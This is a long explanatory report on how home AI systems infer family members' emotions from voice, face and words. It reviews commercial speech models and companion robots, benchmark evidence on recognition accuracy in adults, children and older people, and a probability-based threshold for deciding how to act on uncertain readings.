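# How domestic AI should act on the emotions it infers in family members

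## What domestic AI senses and what it infers

Domestic AI is any AI system that several people use, or live around, in a home, such as a smart speaker in the kitchen, a companion robot or a chatbot on a shared account. Many of these systems now adjust to people through emotion inference, which means guessing what a person feels from their voice, face, words or behaviour. The guess may only make the tone of a single reply gentler, or it may reach other people and last for months. How a system should act on a guess depends partly on how accurate the guess is. It also depends on family relationships, because the person whose mood the system reads is often not the person who bought it.

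In an invented household, Ana set up the smart speaker in the kitchen and controls its settings, which makes her the account holder. She lives with her husband Tom, their children Mia (14) and Leo (5), and the children's grandmother, Ruth. Dana, a childminder, comes on weekdays. Everyone except Ana is a bystander, someone whose emotions the system may infer although they neither set it up nor agreed to it.

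At about six one evening, Mia asks the speaker for help with an algebra problem. Her voice is flat. Leo is crying a few feet away, and Dana is in the room talking to him. Ana and Tom are still at work. The speaker should clearly help with the algebra, but it is much less clear what, if anything, it should do about the other things its microphone picks up.

### From a sound to a record

Up to five steps separate Mia's voice from anything Ana might later read on her phone: a signal, a label, a belief about a person, an action and a stored record.

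The signal is what the sensors capture, and it is fairly crude. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for developers building on its Gemini voice models, specifies sound as 16-bit samples, taken 16,000 times a second, and video as still images, at most one a second. In Ana's kitchen, the sound would mix Mia's question, Leo's crying and Dana's voice.

A label assigns a stretch of that signal either a category, such as "sad" or "neutral", or a position on two numerical scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Mia's question might be labelled low arousal and slightly unpleasant, and Leo's crying high arousal and very unpleasant, but neither label includes a reason for the feeling.

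The label becomes a belief about a person when the system attaches it to someone and treats it as true of them, as in "Mia is unhappy". That requires two more assumptions, that the voice was Mia's and that her manner matched her mood. With three people in the room, the first assumption can be wrong even if the second is right. A system that treats the whole recording as one speaker could mistake Leo's crying for Mia's and infer that algebra makes her cry.

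The speaker might then act on its inference by slowing down, shortening its explanation, suggesting a break, or sending Ana a message. Telling one person what the system has inferred about another is disclosure, which differs from the other actions because nobody can take it back.

The record is what remains afterwards, such as a transcript, an entry in an app, or a note in the system's memory that Mia finds maths stressful. It outlasts the mood and can serve as a signal the next time Mia asks for something. Not every system goes through all five steps. Some go from signal to action without a label, and some store a transcript from which another program draws a conclusion weeks later.

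Sensors detect only expressed emotion, which is what an observer would hear or see in someone's manner. Felt emotion has to be inferred. Mia may sound flat because she is miserable, or because she is tired, has a cold, finds algebra dull, or does not want Dana to notice that anything is wrong. Leo hides less, but his crying could come from a bumped knee as easily as from a parent's absence. A careful system would treat "Mia sounded flat at six o'clock" as an observation and "Mia felt sad" as a hypothesis.

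"Mia is depressed" is a different kind of claim because it covers weeks. Before making it, a clinician would ask about her sleep, appetite, school and friends, and would talk to her. No number of homework questions that Mia asks in a flat voice can replace that assessment. It is still an easy inference to make, because a stored series of momentary readings looks a lot like a history.

### Three routes to an inference

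The simplest design uses a separate emotion classifier, a program that takes in a voice clip, a face or a piece of text and returns a label. The label exists as data, which makes the classifier easier to check. A developer can log the label, ignore it below some level of confidence, delete it after a minute, or remove the classifier and leave the rest of the assistant running.

Speech models can respond to the emotion in a voice without labelling it. Older voice assistants ran three programs in sequence: one turned speech into text, a language model composed a reply, and another program read the reply aloud. The first step lost the speaker's tone, since a transcript of Mia's question looks the same whether she sounds cheerful or wretched. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Nova Sonic, a single model that replaces the sequence, and gave this loss as one reason for it. Amazon's technical report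 describes three connected parts: an encoder that turns sound into numbers, a large language model, and a renderer that produces speech. Amazon trained the system to preserve tone, speaking style and prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech). The flatness in Mia's voice therefore changes the numbers from which the model generates its reply, and the reply comes out softer or slower without the model having to produce the word "sad".

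The user's tone can also change what the assistant recommends. Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, told GeekWire that Nova Sonic would match a user's excitement about Hawaii and would suggest another destination to a user who was not excited. An assistant in the kitchen that did the same would offer Mia an easier problem, or offer to stop for the night, when she had asked only for help with her current one.

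A language model can also draw conclusions from words alone, including those in earlier conversations. "I'm never going to get this" is informative in any tone of voice, and more so if Mia asked last week how many tests a person can fail. This method needs no microphone, but it combines easily with the others because Nova Sonic transcribes what the user says and developers can pass the transcript on. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the example of an electronics maker that sends transcripts from its contact centre to a different AI application to measure customer sentiment. So even if a product's speech model never outputs an emotion label, its transcripts may go to another model that does. Remembered conversations also make it easiest to turn a passing mood into a claim about mental health, because they cover weeks rather than a single moment. On a shared account, they may come from more than one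 person, so a model could combine Tom's questions about insomnia with Mia's about exams and attribute both to the same person.

### Why tone is hard to see or switch off inside a speech model

*Handling output events with the bidirectional API*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, lists what the first version of Nova Sonic sent back to a developer's program: a transcript of the user's speech, any request to an outside tool, the text and audio of the reply, and counts of the tokens (small units of speech or text) the model processed. The output had no field for emotion. If Mia asked the same question twice, once brightly and once flatly, the two transcripts could be identical. The difference might show only in the sound of the replies, so an auditor would have to compare recordings and rule out the model's ordinary variation between runs.

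Amazon's first Nova Sonic model reached its end of life on September 14, 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Sonic*, but its successor also adapts how it speaks to how the user speaks. AWS's *Speech-to-Speech (Amazon Nova 2 Sonic)* lists as a key feature speech that "dynamically adjusts delivery based on the prosody of the input speech", and lists no setting to turn this off.

Developers using Google's Gemini 2.5 voice model can turn on "affective dialog", which makes the model adapt its response style to the speaker's expression and tone. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists the feature as not yet supported in that later model. For Gemini 3.8 Live, the current model, Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* marks the setting as inapplicable. The same page describes another feature, proactive audio, as included in 3.8 Live, but does not say this about affective dialog. A developer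 relying on that page could not tell whether the new model adapts to tone all the time or not at all.

Amazon's technical report describes plain-language prompts that steer Nova Sonic's tone and style, so the developer of a product for families could include an instruction like "use the same even voice with everyone". That instruction is meant to shape the model's output, but the model still receives Mia's tone as input. The surest way to remove tone is to convert speech to text before it reaches the main model, which means going back to the older sequence of three programs and accepting stiffer conversation. The model could still infer emotion from the words.

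The behaviour can also change without anyone at home doing anything. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, Amazon updated how Nova 2 Sonic generates speech between May 21 and May 28, 2026, automatically and in place. The stated aims were harmless, such as fewer misread phone numbers and a steadier voice. Still, a family whose assistant ran on that model would have had a changed assistant by June, and any test of its manner from April would have been out of date.

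### What is on sale in late 2026

Amazon's current speech model is Nova 2.5 Sonic. AWS's *Amazon Nova Foundation Models* offers it to developers for customer support, interactive learning and "voice-enabled personal assistants", and does not mention emotion. When Nova Sonic launched in 2025, VentureBeat reported that Alexa+, the assistant people have at home, used only two parts of it, a speech encoder and a speech synthesiser. Such an encoder could carry tone of voice into Alexa+, but the report does not establish that Alexa+ changes its manner when Mia sounds flat.

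The hardware is spreading regardless. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a new Echo Dot speaker at $99.99, children's versions at $109.99, and an Echo Studio speaker with a camera that lets the owner view the room from the Alexa app. Amazon reports that hundreds of millions of people use the new Alexa, but does not mention reading their moods. *How to change Amazon Alexa's voice and personality* (Godwin, 2026) explains that owners can change both by voice command or in the app. Those options do not let users make Alexa disregard their tone of voice.

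Google released Gemini 3.8 Live on September 15, 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presents it as a model for natural conversation. Its Extended Thinking version runs Gemini Live, Google's consumer voice chat, according to *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026).

Chinese makers of companion robots are far more open about emotion because it is what they sell. The business newspaper 经济参考报, in *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), reported that the Guangxi region had bought 35 Fubao KZ100 robots, at about 10,000 yuan each, for welfare homes and community care centres. The KZ100 is designed for older people living at home, like Ruth, and is supposed to recognise anxiety and talk the person through it. UBTech's U1, a lifelike humanoid, supposedly distinguishes more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy.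 Haier's Haiwa robot detects falls and alerts the family at once, so it already has a way to tell relatives about someone's condition, though it is used for falls rather than moods.

These companies advertise more than they document. GeekWire reported Amazon's launch claim that Nova Sonic adapts to users' emotions, so that an angry caller might hear a calm, steady voice in return. The technical report gives results for speech recognition, instruction following, tool use and speed, but it contains no test of emotion recognition. It does include a listening test, in which people compared replies from Nova Sonic and rival models across 200 short exchanges, but they judged only the overall quality of the response. Amazon also had testers probe whether the model's vocal tone could become manipulative, meaning that it could influence people by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it.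 The report lists this as a risk area but gives no result. The documents therefore support the claim that the model's delivery changes with the speaker's prosody, but not that it can identify who is upset.

UBTech's 90% is even harder to interpret. The newspaper doesn't describe a test, so we can't know whether the people in it were actors or families, or who decided what they were feeling. Measured accuracy is generally lower in ordinary life than in a laboratory. People inside the industry are more modest. In the same article, Cong Dachao, who directs strategy for Haier's home robots, names memory, reasoning and the understanding of emotion as the core weaknesses of companion robots. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026) reports that the professor Ren Fuji told a forum at the Wuzhen summit in November 2026 that current models can hardly recognise joy or anger.

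### Why a home differs from a one-user chat

An adult who types to a chatbot on their own phone writes the words, gets the reply, controls the settings and can read the history. In Ana's kitchen, three people divide these roles. Leo cries, Mia gets the reply, and Ana controls the settings and can open the record.

Makers design for this kind of shared use. At the Japanese launch of Alexa+ in October 2026, Gianmaria Visconti, who manages Alexa in the Asia-Pacific region, argued that most AI products suit individuals and that everyone in a household should be able to benefit from AI by voice. His examples were helping children with homework, as with Mia's algebra question, and helping older people with their medicines (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026).

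In a shared room, the system also processes speech that nobody addressed to it. In Google Cloud's example of proactive audio, two people chat about cooking. The model stays silent while one praises French food and speaks only when they start discussing pizza. To stay silent at the right moments, it has to process the whole conversation, and Google bills developers for the incoming audio whether or not the model replies. A speaker that waits for a wake word takes in less, but once Mia has said the word, the microphone also picks up whatever Dana is saying to Leo.

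The consequences of an inference then depend on who holds power over whom. Ana employs Dana and could fire her over a note in the app that Dana sounded irritated with Leo, whether or not the note is right. Dana may never learn that the note exists. Ana and Tom are Mia's parents and can question her about a bad mood she had chosen to keep to herself. Ruth may depend on Ana and Tom for care, which would give her a reason to sound more cheerful than she is.

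These people also can't easily get away from the speaker, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can close the window. Leo is five and lives there, Mia does her homework where the family does everything else, and Ruth has no other home. Dana could leave, but she would lose her wages, and nobody asked her before the speaker began picking up her voice.

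## How accurately machines read emotion in adults and children

Researchers measure how well a machine reads emotion by comparing its output with a right answer. Some use the emotion an actor was trying to express, others use the emotion listeners or viewers perceived, and a few ask people what they felt. A system can do well by one standard and badly by another. Ana's family would care most about what they feel, which is the hardest to establish because recordings often come without any account of the person's feelings.

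### Whether expressions reveal feelings

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) each have a facial expression common to all cultures. His main evidence, outlined in *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images*, was that people from Western and Eastern cultures largely agreed on which emotion word matched each face. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that adults label a standard set of expression photographs correctly about 80% of the time.

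Viewers' agreement that a photograph shows anger does not show that people make that face when they feel angry. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that researchers have often confused how viewers label a face with what the person in the photograph felt, because most of the photographs show poses. For some of the most widely used sets, researchers got an expression of disgust by telling people to wrinkle their nose, part their lips and pull down the lower lip. The people photographed did not have to feel disgusted, so a viewer who answers "disgust" has recognised a pose.

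*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that the same scowl or smile can express different emotions, depending on the person, the situation and the culture. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the review, says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30% for adults in urban cultures. A camera that relied on scowls alone to detect anger would therefore miss at least 70% of it, even if it caught every scowl. It would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they are concentrating, as a child might over algebra.

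A later meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found a similar figure. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that people made the predicted face in an average of 22% of the episodes in which they felt the matching emotion. The correlation between face and emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

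Some critics of Ekman go further and treat facial expressions mainly as messages to other people. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, an "angry" face may convey condemnation and a "sad" one disappointment, whatever the person feels. On this view, Ana could frown at Leo for throwing food without being angry.

Defenders of basic emotions accept that expressions vary but explain the variation differently. They think anger tends to produce a scowl, but that influences such as social rules about what to show, deliberate self-control and differences in facial muscles then change or hide it. Dana, at work in someone else's kitchen, has good reason to hide a scowl. The two sides disagree about why her face stays blank, but a camera would miss her anger either way. Dawel and colleagues, who cite both the meta-analysis and a reply to it by Witkower and colleagues, conclude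 that certain faces accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but the link is weak and variable.

The link between feeling and expression can be much stronger in the right conditions. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* looked at competitive tennis matches. After winning a point, players tended to look more positive when they felt more positive than usual, with a within-person correlation of 0.58. After a lost point, the correlation for negative feelings was 0.64. Each extra unit of intensity in a player's positive feelings roughly doubled the odds of a visible expression, whether the players or outside coders rated the expression. But tennis is an unusually easy case because the event is obvious, feelings run high, and the comparison is only between good and bad. A system in Ana's kitchen would have to tell tiredness from sadness without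 knowing what had happened at school.

Culture further complicates the link between emotion and facial expression. Japanese adults in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* could imitate photographs of all the predicted faces, but when they responded to emotional scenarios, they clearly produced only the faces for happiness and surprise.

Barrett told Northeastern University that under ideal conditions software can detect whether a face matches a scowl, but not what the scowl means. She said that understanding it requires context, including posture and the sound of the voice. A smart speaker picks up the voice but not the face, so its accuracy needs a separate test.

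### Voices under good conditions

*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial and open AI systems on recordings that were about as easy as possible. Speakers performed a short script in three different emotions, all of which suited the script, so the words gave few clues to the emotion. A reviewer then discarded clips in which the emotion was wrong or unclear. The test has 280 clips from 52 speaker accounts, with 40 clips for each of seven labels. Every clip has one speaker, an American accent and no background noise.

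Random guessing would get 14.3% of the clips right. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 44.3%, and the average was 35.1%. Hume's prosody service scored 38.0% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 37.9%. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 came last with 27.9%. The results do not cover the newer Gemini 3.8 Live.

The averages by emotion are more informative. Recall is the share of real cases of an emotion that a system detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

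| Emotion in the clip | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 76.2% | 24.0% |
| Happy | 40.8% | 39.7% |
| Angry | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Sad | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Disgusted | 22.1% | 41.1% |
| Fearful | 15.0% | 78.3% |
| Surprised | 15.0% | 36.0% |

The systems had high recall for neutral speech because they overused the label. They labelled clips neutral 45.3% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral, and three-quarters of those labels were wrong. They labelled 110 of 240 sad performances and 113 of 240 fearful ones neutral. If Mia's assistant classified her voice as neutral, that would be poor evidence that she was fine.

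The systems also failed in different ways. Gemini recognised 70% of the sad clips but only one of the 40 surprised ones. Hume's service recognised none of the fearful clips. OpenAI's model labelled almost 70% of all clips neutral, while about half of Gemini's answers were negative emotions. A family that switched assistants could therefore go from a system that misses distress to one that detects it where there is none.

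Debaupte and colleagues also tried an easier version, in which a system only had to get right whether an emotion was positive, negative or neutral. They left out surprise, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. Average accuracy rose to 49.2%, and the best system reached 66.2%. But four of the six remaining emotions are negative, so a program that answered "negative" every time would have scored 66.7%.

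The 78.3% precision for fear would not hold in a home either, because precision depends on the base rate, which is how common a state is among the moments a system observes. In the test, one clip in seven was fearful. If one moment in a hundred were fearful at home, and the systems made errors at the same rates, they would correctly detect fear 15 times in 10,000 moments and raise about 69 false alarms. Precision would fall to 18%.

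UBTech claims that its U1 robot recognizes more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. That would be twice Gemini's score, and on a harder task, since random guessing among 20 equally common emotions would be right 5% of the time. The robot may use more than voice, since 经济参考报 says products of this kind use models that combine voice, facial expression and body movement. But a score above 90% can also result from how a developer runs the test.

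### How a test can inflate its own score

Academic papers on emotion in speech routinely report accuracy above 90%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) suspected that many of the models tested had learned the voices of particular actors. RAVDESS, a popular collection, contains 60 clips from each of 24 actors. If a researcher shuffles the clips and sets aside a fifth for testing, the model trains on about 48 clips of each actor and is tested on the other 12. It can do well by learning how those actors perform anger, even if it has learned little about how anyone else does. Some researchers also make copies of each clip with added noise or a different pitch before they divide the collection, so the test may include an altered version of a training clip.

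Baah-Mensah and Owusu trained seven model configurations from five published papers twice, once with the same speakers in training and testing, as many papers had done, and once with the test speakers excluded from training. Excluding the test speakers lowered accuracy by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points across 21 combinations of model and collection. The EmoFormer model dropped from 91.5% to 55.2% on the RAVDESS collection. The largest fall, from 88.1% to 25.0%, came on the SAVEE collection, where guessing would have scored 14.3%.

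Memorised voices probably don't account for all of that drop. SAVEE has only four speakers, so holding one out leaves at most three to train on, and a model may do badly because that is too little variety. But EmoFormer also lost 31 points on EARS, which has 107 speakers. The model that lost the least accuracy used a speech encoder already trained on 960 hours of ordinary, unlabelled speech. It fell from 96.8% to 89.9% on a German collection, EMO-DB, and from 84.7% to 70.8% on RAVDESS. Large and varied training may therefore reduce the problem, although the audit included only one model of that type.

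The lower scores are the relevant ones for Ana's family, whose voices would not normally be in a developer's training data.

Repeated sentences offer another shortcut. In EMO-DB, ten actors speak the same ten sentences, so the training data includes every test sentence, whichever recordings a researcher holds out. Dietrich (2026), in *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, listened to the recordings and noticed that the actors all performed sadness with long pauses and anger in a clipped rhythm. A model can learn such patterns for each sentence. One trained classifier has scored 92.7% on EMO-DB.

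Dietrich played the same 535 recordings to Gemini 2.5 Flash and let it describe the emotion in its own words. Its answers matched the official label 30.1% of the time. Part of the gap is due to vocabulary, since a reasonable description can still fail to match the label. More worryingly, Gemini's stated confidence averaged 0.82 out of 1 and barely changed with its accuracy. It averaged 0.83 for neutral recordings, where 65.8% of answers matched, and 0.81 for bored ones, where only 12.3% matched, although Dietrich found the boredom easy to hear. A product that ignored low-confidence readings would have kept most of these mistakes.

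### Natural speech and listeners who disagree

People in ordinary conversation rarely act out an emotion for the listener. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on speech from real appointments at a hospital in Shenzhen. They took one clip of 5 to 50 seconds from each of 31 patients and 34 relatives. Trained researchers listened to the clips and voted on the emotion in each.

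Two of the models, SenseVoice and FunASR, gave identical answers and got 40 of the 65 clips right, or 61.5%. But the researchers had judged 38 clips neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have got 38 right, or 58.5%. The two models recognised 37 of the 38 neutral clips and three of the six happy ones, but none of the nine sad, five fearful, three angry or four surprised clips. The third model, emotion2vec+, recognised one sad clip but scored lower overall.

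The same predictions can also yield a score above 90%. One way to calculate accuracy is to take each emotion separately and count every clip on which the model was right about whether that emotion was present:

accuracy for one emotion = (correct detections + correct rejections) / all clips

SenseVoice missed all three angry clips but never labelled the other 62 "angry", so its accuracy for anger was 62/65, or 95.4%. When Yeung and colleagues averaged such figures and gave the rare emotions more weight, SenseVoice scored 92.5%. A different formula, which gave more weight to each clip of a rare emotion, produced 24.6%. A manufacturer could therefore advertise accuracy above 90% for a system that missed every sad, frightened or angry person in its test.

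The clinic's labels were also unreliable. Yeung and colleagues measured agreement among the listeners on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The median was 0.23. The average was 0.76 for happy clips but 0.08 for fearful ones. The study can't establish how often these models miss fear in general, because it had only five fearful clips and the listeners agreed so little about them. It does show that trained listeners struggled to identify fear by ear, so developers would have trouble getting reliable examples to train on.

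When listeners disagree, most tests take the majority's answer and discard the rest. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the minority's answers where possible. If one of five listeners hears neutral speech in a clip, two hear anger and two hear sadness, the right answer is 20% neutral, 40% angry and 40% sad, and a model does well by matching those proportions. This suits a home, where Tom might think Mia sounds sulky while Ruth thinks she sounds tired, and a vote wouldn't settle who is right.

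VoxEmo covers 35 collections of speech in 15 languages, and five of the collections include individual listeners' votes on the emotion they heard. Zhang and colleagues gave two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, five differently worded prompts and treated the five answers as votes. The combined answers usually matched the spread of the listeners' votes more closely than answers to a single direct prompt did. They conclude that speech models of this kind are uniquely good at reflecting human disagreement, but their evidence for "uniquely" is thin. They compare these models with conventional classifiers only on picking a single label, and the conventional classifiers generally did better at that.

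The wording of the prompt had a large effect. On one collection, Qwen2-Audio's score differed by 49 points between the best and worst prompts. A developer who rewrote a product's instructions for an unrelated reason could change how the product reads emotion without noticing.

VoxEmo also allows a larger comparison of acted and natural speech than the clinic did. After further training on each collection, Qwen2-Audio averaged 66.0 out of 100 on acted recordings and 40.1 on natural ones from sources such as podcasts, television and talk shows. The score combines precision and recall and counts every emotion equally, so a model can't raise it much by answering "neutral".

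### Children's faces

Some home devices have cameras, but most models that classify faces have learned from adults. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five widely used models on four collections of photographs of children. In the easiest collection, children posed for a studio camera, facing straight ahead. Four of the models got between 89% and 96% of those pictures right, and the fifth got 66%. In the hardest, called CAFE, children aged two to eight showed more varied expressions, some with open mouths and some with closed. The models got between 49% and 64% of those right.

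Untrained adults average 66% on CAFE, so the best models came close to human accuracy. Part of the drop therefore comes from ambiguous photographs rather than a weakness specific to machines.

All five models tended to misclassify fear as surprise. On average, they labeled 56% of the fearful faces in CAFE as surprised and only 38% as fearful. People make this mistake less often. In *The Umeå University Database of Facial Expressions*, viewers correctly identified 73% of posed fearful faces, compared with 88% of all faces, and surprise was one of the few emotions they regularly confused with the intended one.

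Open mouths explain much of the models' error. The models got 69% of closed-mouth pictures right but only 46% of open-mouth ones, and 65% of their mistakes on open-mouth pictures were answers of "surprised". The more the jaw dropped, the more of the models answered "surprised". Part of the accuracy gap arose because the two groups of pictures contained different mixtures of emotions. After Hallmen and colleagues corrected for that, the gap shrank to between 10 and 21 points, depending on the model. That would still matter for Leo, whose mouth is open whenever he cries, laughs or talks.

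The models were also less accurate for South Asian children (53%) than for White (61%) or Black (60%) children. The sample included only ten South Asian children, and Hallmen and colleagues call the result exploratory. They suspect that the adult training pictures included too few South Asian faces. Skin tone alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy was nearly equal for Black and White children. Accuracy was about six percentage points lower when children looked away from the camera, as they do most of the time at home.

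Videos of spontaneous reactions were harder still. On one set, the five models scored between 30% and 42%, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34%. On another, they scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These models classify one frame at a time, and a talking child's mouth movements can look like an expression in a still image. Models that follow movement over time might do better, but the audit did not include any.

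A small amount of retraining reduced the weakness with photographs. A face model first converts a picture into a long list of numbers, and a final layer converts those numbers into a label. Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the final layer, using pictures of both adults and children. On CAFE children who were not in the training pictures, accuracy rose from between 58% and 66% to between 81% and 87%. Accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5 points. Pictures of 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the improvement. So the models were already extracting the relevant details from children's faces, but the final layer was separating emotions by boundaries that fit adults.

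The improvement transferred poorly to new collections. When Hallmen and colleagues retrained the final layer on three of the collections and tested it on the fourth, two models gained four or five points on average, one barely changed and two got worse. The retrained models had also beaten the 66% that adults achieve on CAFE, which suggests that they had partly learned how the children in that collection posed for its photographers. To get the same benefit in Ana's home, a robot maker would need labelled pictures of children like Leo in rooms like hers.

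### Teenagers, older people and those the tests leave out

In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) compared speakers close in age to Mia and Ruth. They asked 12 Danish teenagers, aged 15 to 19, and 12 adults, aged 55 to 82, to say "It is time to get ready" in happy, sad, angry and calm voices, in English and in Danish. A model rated each recording for valence and arousal, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the intended emotion. They found no significant difference between the age groups or the languages.

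With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The model may also have been equally poor for everyone. Its average errors for happiness ranged from 0.47 to 0.59. If the main study kept the targets from its pilot, a program that placed every recording at the exact centre of both scales would have had an error of 0.5 for happiness. The model did better on sadness, with errors of 0.29 to 0.40.

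Several of the teenagers interviewed described changing their voice on purpose, for example to let a friend know that they were upset with them. A teenager's tone, including Mia's, may be a message to a particular person, and a smart speaker that picks it up cannot determine who it was meant for.

Few people of Ruth's age appear in the data these systems learn from. Borre and colleagues cite a survey in which only five of 92 speech collections included people over 65. The clinic study in Shenzhen had no age limit for adults, but it excluded anyone with a speech impairment, severe cognitive impairment or psychological illness. Those criteria would have ruled out some of the older people for whom companies design companion robots.

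Evidence about younger children's voices is weaker than the evidence about their faces. None of the speech studies above gives separate results for anyone under 15, so a high score on adult actors can't support a claim about Leo's crying. On faces, the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues included infants and children, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, and found no general support for the idea that faces reliably reveal particular emotions. Babies need separate treatment because the youngest children in Hallmen and colleagues' photographs were two, and the study did not test the tools built specifically for infants' facial movements.

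Autistic people may express emotion in ways that are rare in these models' training data. Dawel and colleagues list autism among the conditions that researchers study for their effects on facial expression. But the face audit and the voice benchmarks don't report accuracy separately for autistic people, so their averages would not reveal a system that consistently misread an autistic child.

### Other languages, words and combined signals

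Without further training, the better of VoxEmo's two models got about 30% of Thai clips right when choosing from five emotions, and 31% of Turkish clips when choosing from four. Guessing would have scored 20% and 25%. On one English collection with seven emotions, the best result was 77%. Language may not explain the difference, because the collections also differ in their actors, scripts and recording conditions, and neither model got above 23% on another English collection. Qwen2-Audio may also have been trained on some of the English recordings, since its developers have not disclosed its training data. After further training on each collection, it reached 73% in Thai and 53% in Turkish.

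Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish one word from another, and Yeung and colleagues warn that a model trained mostly on other languages may mistake those changes of pitch for emotion. Their patients also had regional accents and sometimes switched into English, as people in many bilingual homes do.

Transcribing speech before judging its emotion helps some models in some settings. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen2-Audio to do this, its score improved on six of the seven collections of natural speech. Its score fell on 22 of the 28 acted collections, where actors often repeat the same sentence in every emotion, so the words don't help. Audio Flamingo 3's score fell on all seven natural collections. A developer would therefore have to test the particular combination of model and setting.

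Dietrich's second experiment shows how much the words can matter. In a speech to the German parliament, the politician Felix Banaszak said "Das ist wirklich peinlich" ("That is truly embarrassing"). The acoustic model emotion2vec, which used only the sound, classified his energetic delivery as happy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both the recording and the transcript, rated it strongly negative. Across the speech, Gemini's ratings of pleasantness had a correlation of 0.66 with a separate score for emotional rhetoric, compared with 0.10 for the acoustic model's ratings. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the three language models used to produce that separate score, which may explain some of its higher correlation.

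That was also one adult at a lectern, with a complete transcript, whereas in Ana's kitchen several people often talk at once. None of these studies put a device in a home and compared its readings over days or weeks with what the people living there said they felt.

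## Choosing a response when the reading is uncertain

If the speaker in Ana's kitchen labels Mia's algebra question "sad", whether it should do anything depends on how likely the label is to be right and how bad each possible response would be if the label were wrong.

### How much one label is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, combines a system's error rates with the base rate of the emotion:

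chance that the label is right = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate for an emotion is the share of utterances without that emotion that the system labels with it. Debaupte and colleagues tested six systems on acted clips and published the pooled counts. Of the systems' 240 answers about sad clips, 92 were "sad", a recall of 38.3%. Of their 1,439 answers about other clips, 155 were "sad", a false-alarm rate of 10.8%.

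If 2% of what people say in the kitchen sounded sad, 200 of every 10,000 utterances would be sad, and the system would catch 77 of them. It would also mislabel 1,056 of the other 9,800 as sad, so only about 7% of its sad labels would be right. Fear labels would be right more often, 18% of the time at the 1% base rate used earlier, because the systems rarely applied them by mistake (a false-alarm rate of 0.7%).

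Both base rates are assumptions, and error rates from acted clips may not hold in a home. Surveys of what people feel also differ widely. People reported feeling sad 20% of the time in *Emotions in Everyday Life*, but students chose "sad" in 3.4% of their entries in *Tracking everyday emotional experiences in university students*. At the same error rates, a sad label would be right 47% of the time with the first figure and 11% with the second. A developer would need to know how often people sound sad, which neither survey measured.

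The sad label multiplies the odds of sadness by about 3.6 (38.3 divided by 10.8), whatever the base rate. A second sad label would raise the probability from 7% to roughly 20%, but only if the errors in the two labels were independent. If Mia has a cold, every question she asks that evening may sound sad, and ten sad labels would be little more evidence than one. What she says, for example that she failed a test, could easily be stronger evidence than her tone. Debaupte and colleagues similarly advise developers to treat these readings as one uncertain signal among others and never to let them alone control an action.

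### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the reading is right. Compared with doing nothing, a response brings a benefit B if the reading is right and a cost C if it is wrong. The expected gain is therefore pB − (1 − p)C, and the response is worth making when

p > C / (B + C)

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) derives an equivalent rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and guessed whether they wanted to schedule a meeting. The table applies the rule to three responses, using invented values for benefits and harms on a common scale.

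| Response to a sad label | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soften the voice | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Ask a question | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Call for outside help | 5 | 45 | 90% |

A label with a 7% chance of being right would justify only a softer voice, while one with a 47% chance would also justify a question. When more than one response clears its threshold, the best one has the highest expected gain. With these numbers, softening the voice is better than asking until the probability reaches 24%. Horvitz likewise gave LookOut two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking the user, and a higher one between asking and opening the calendar.

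LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted the service, which is different from the probability that a label is right. Some sad people don't want to be treated differently. If only half of sad people would welcome a softer voice, the 7% drops below 4%, and even softening no longer passes.

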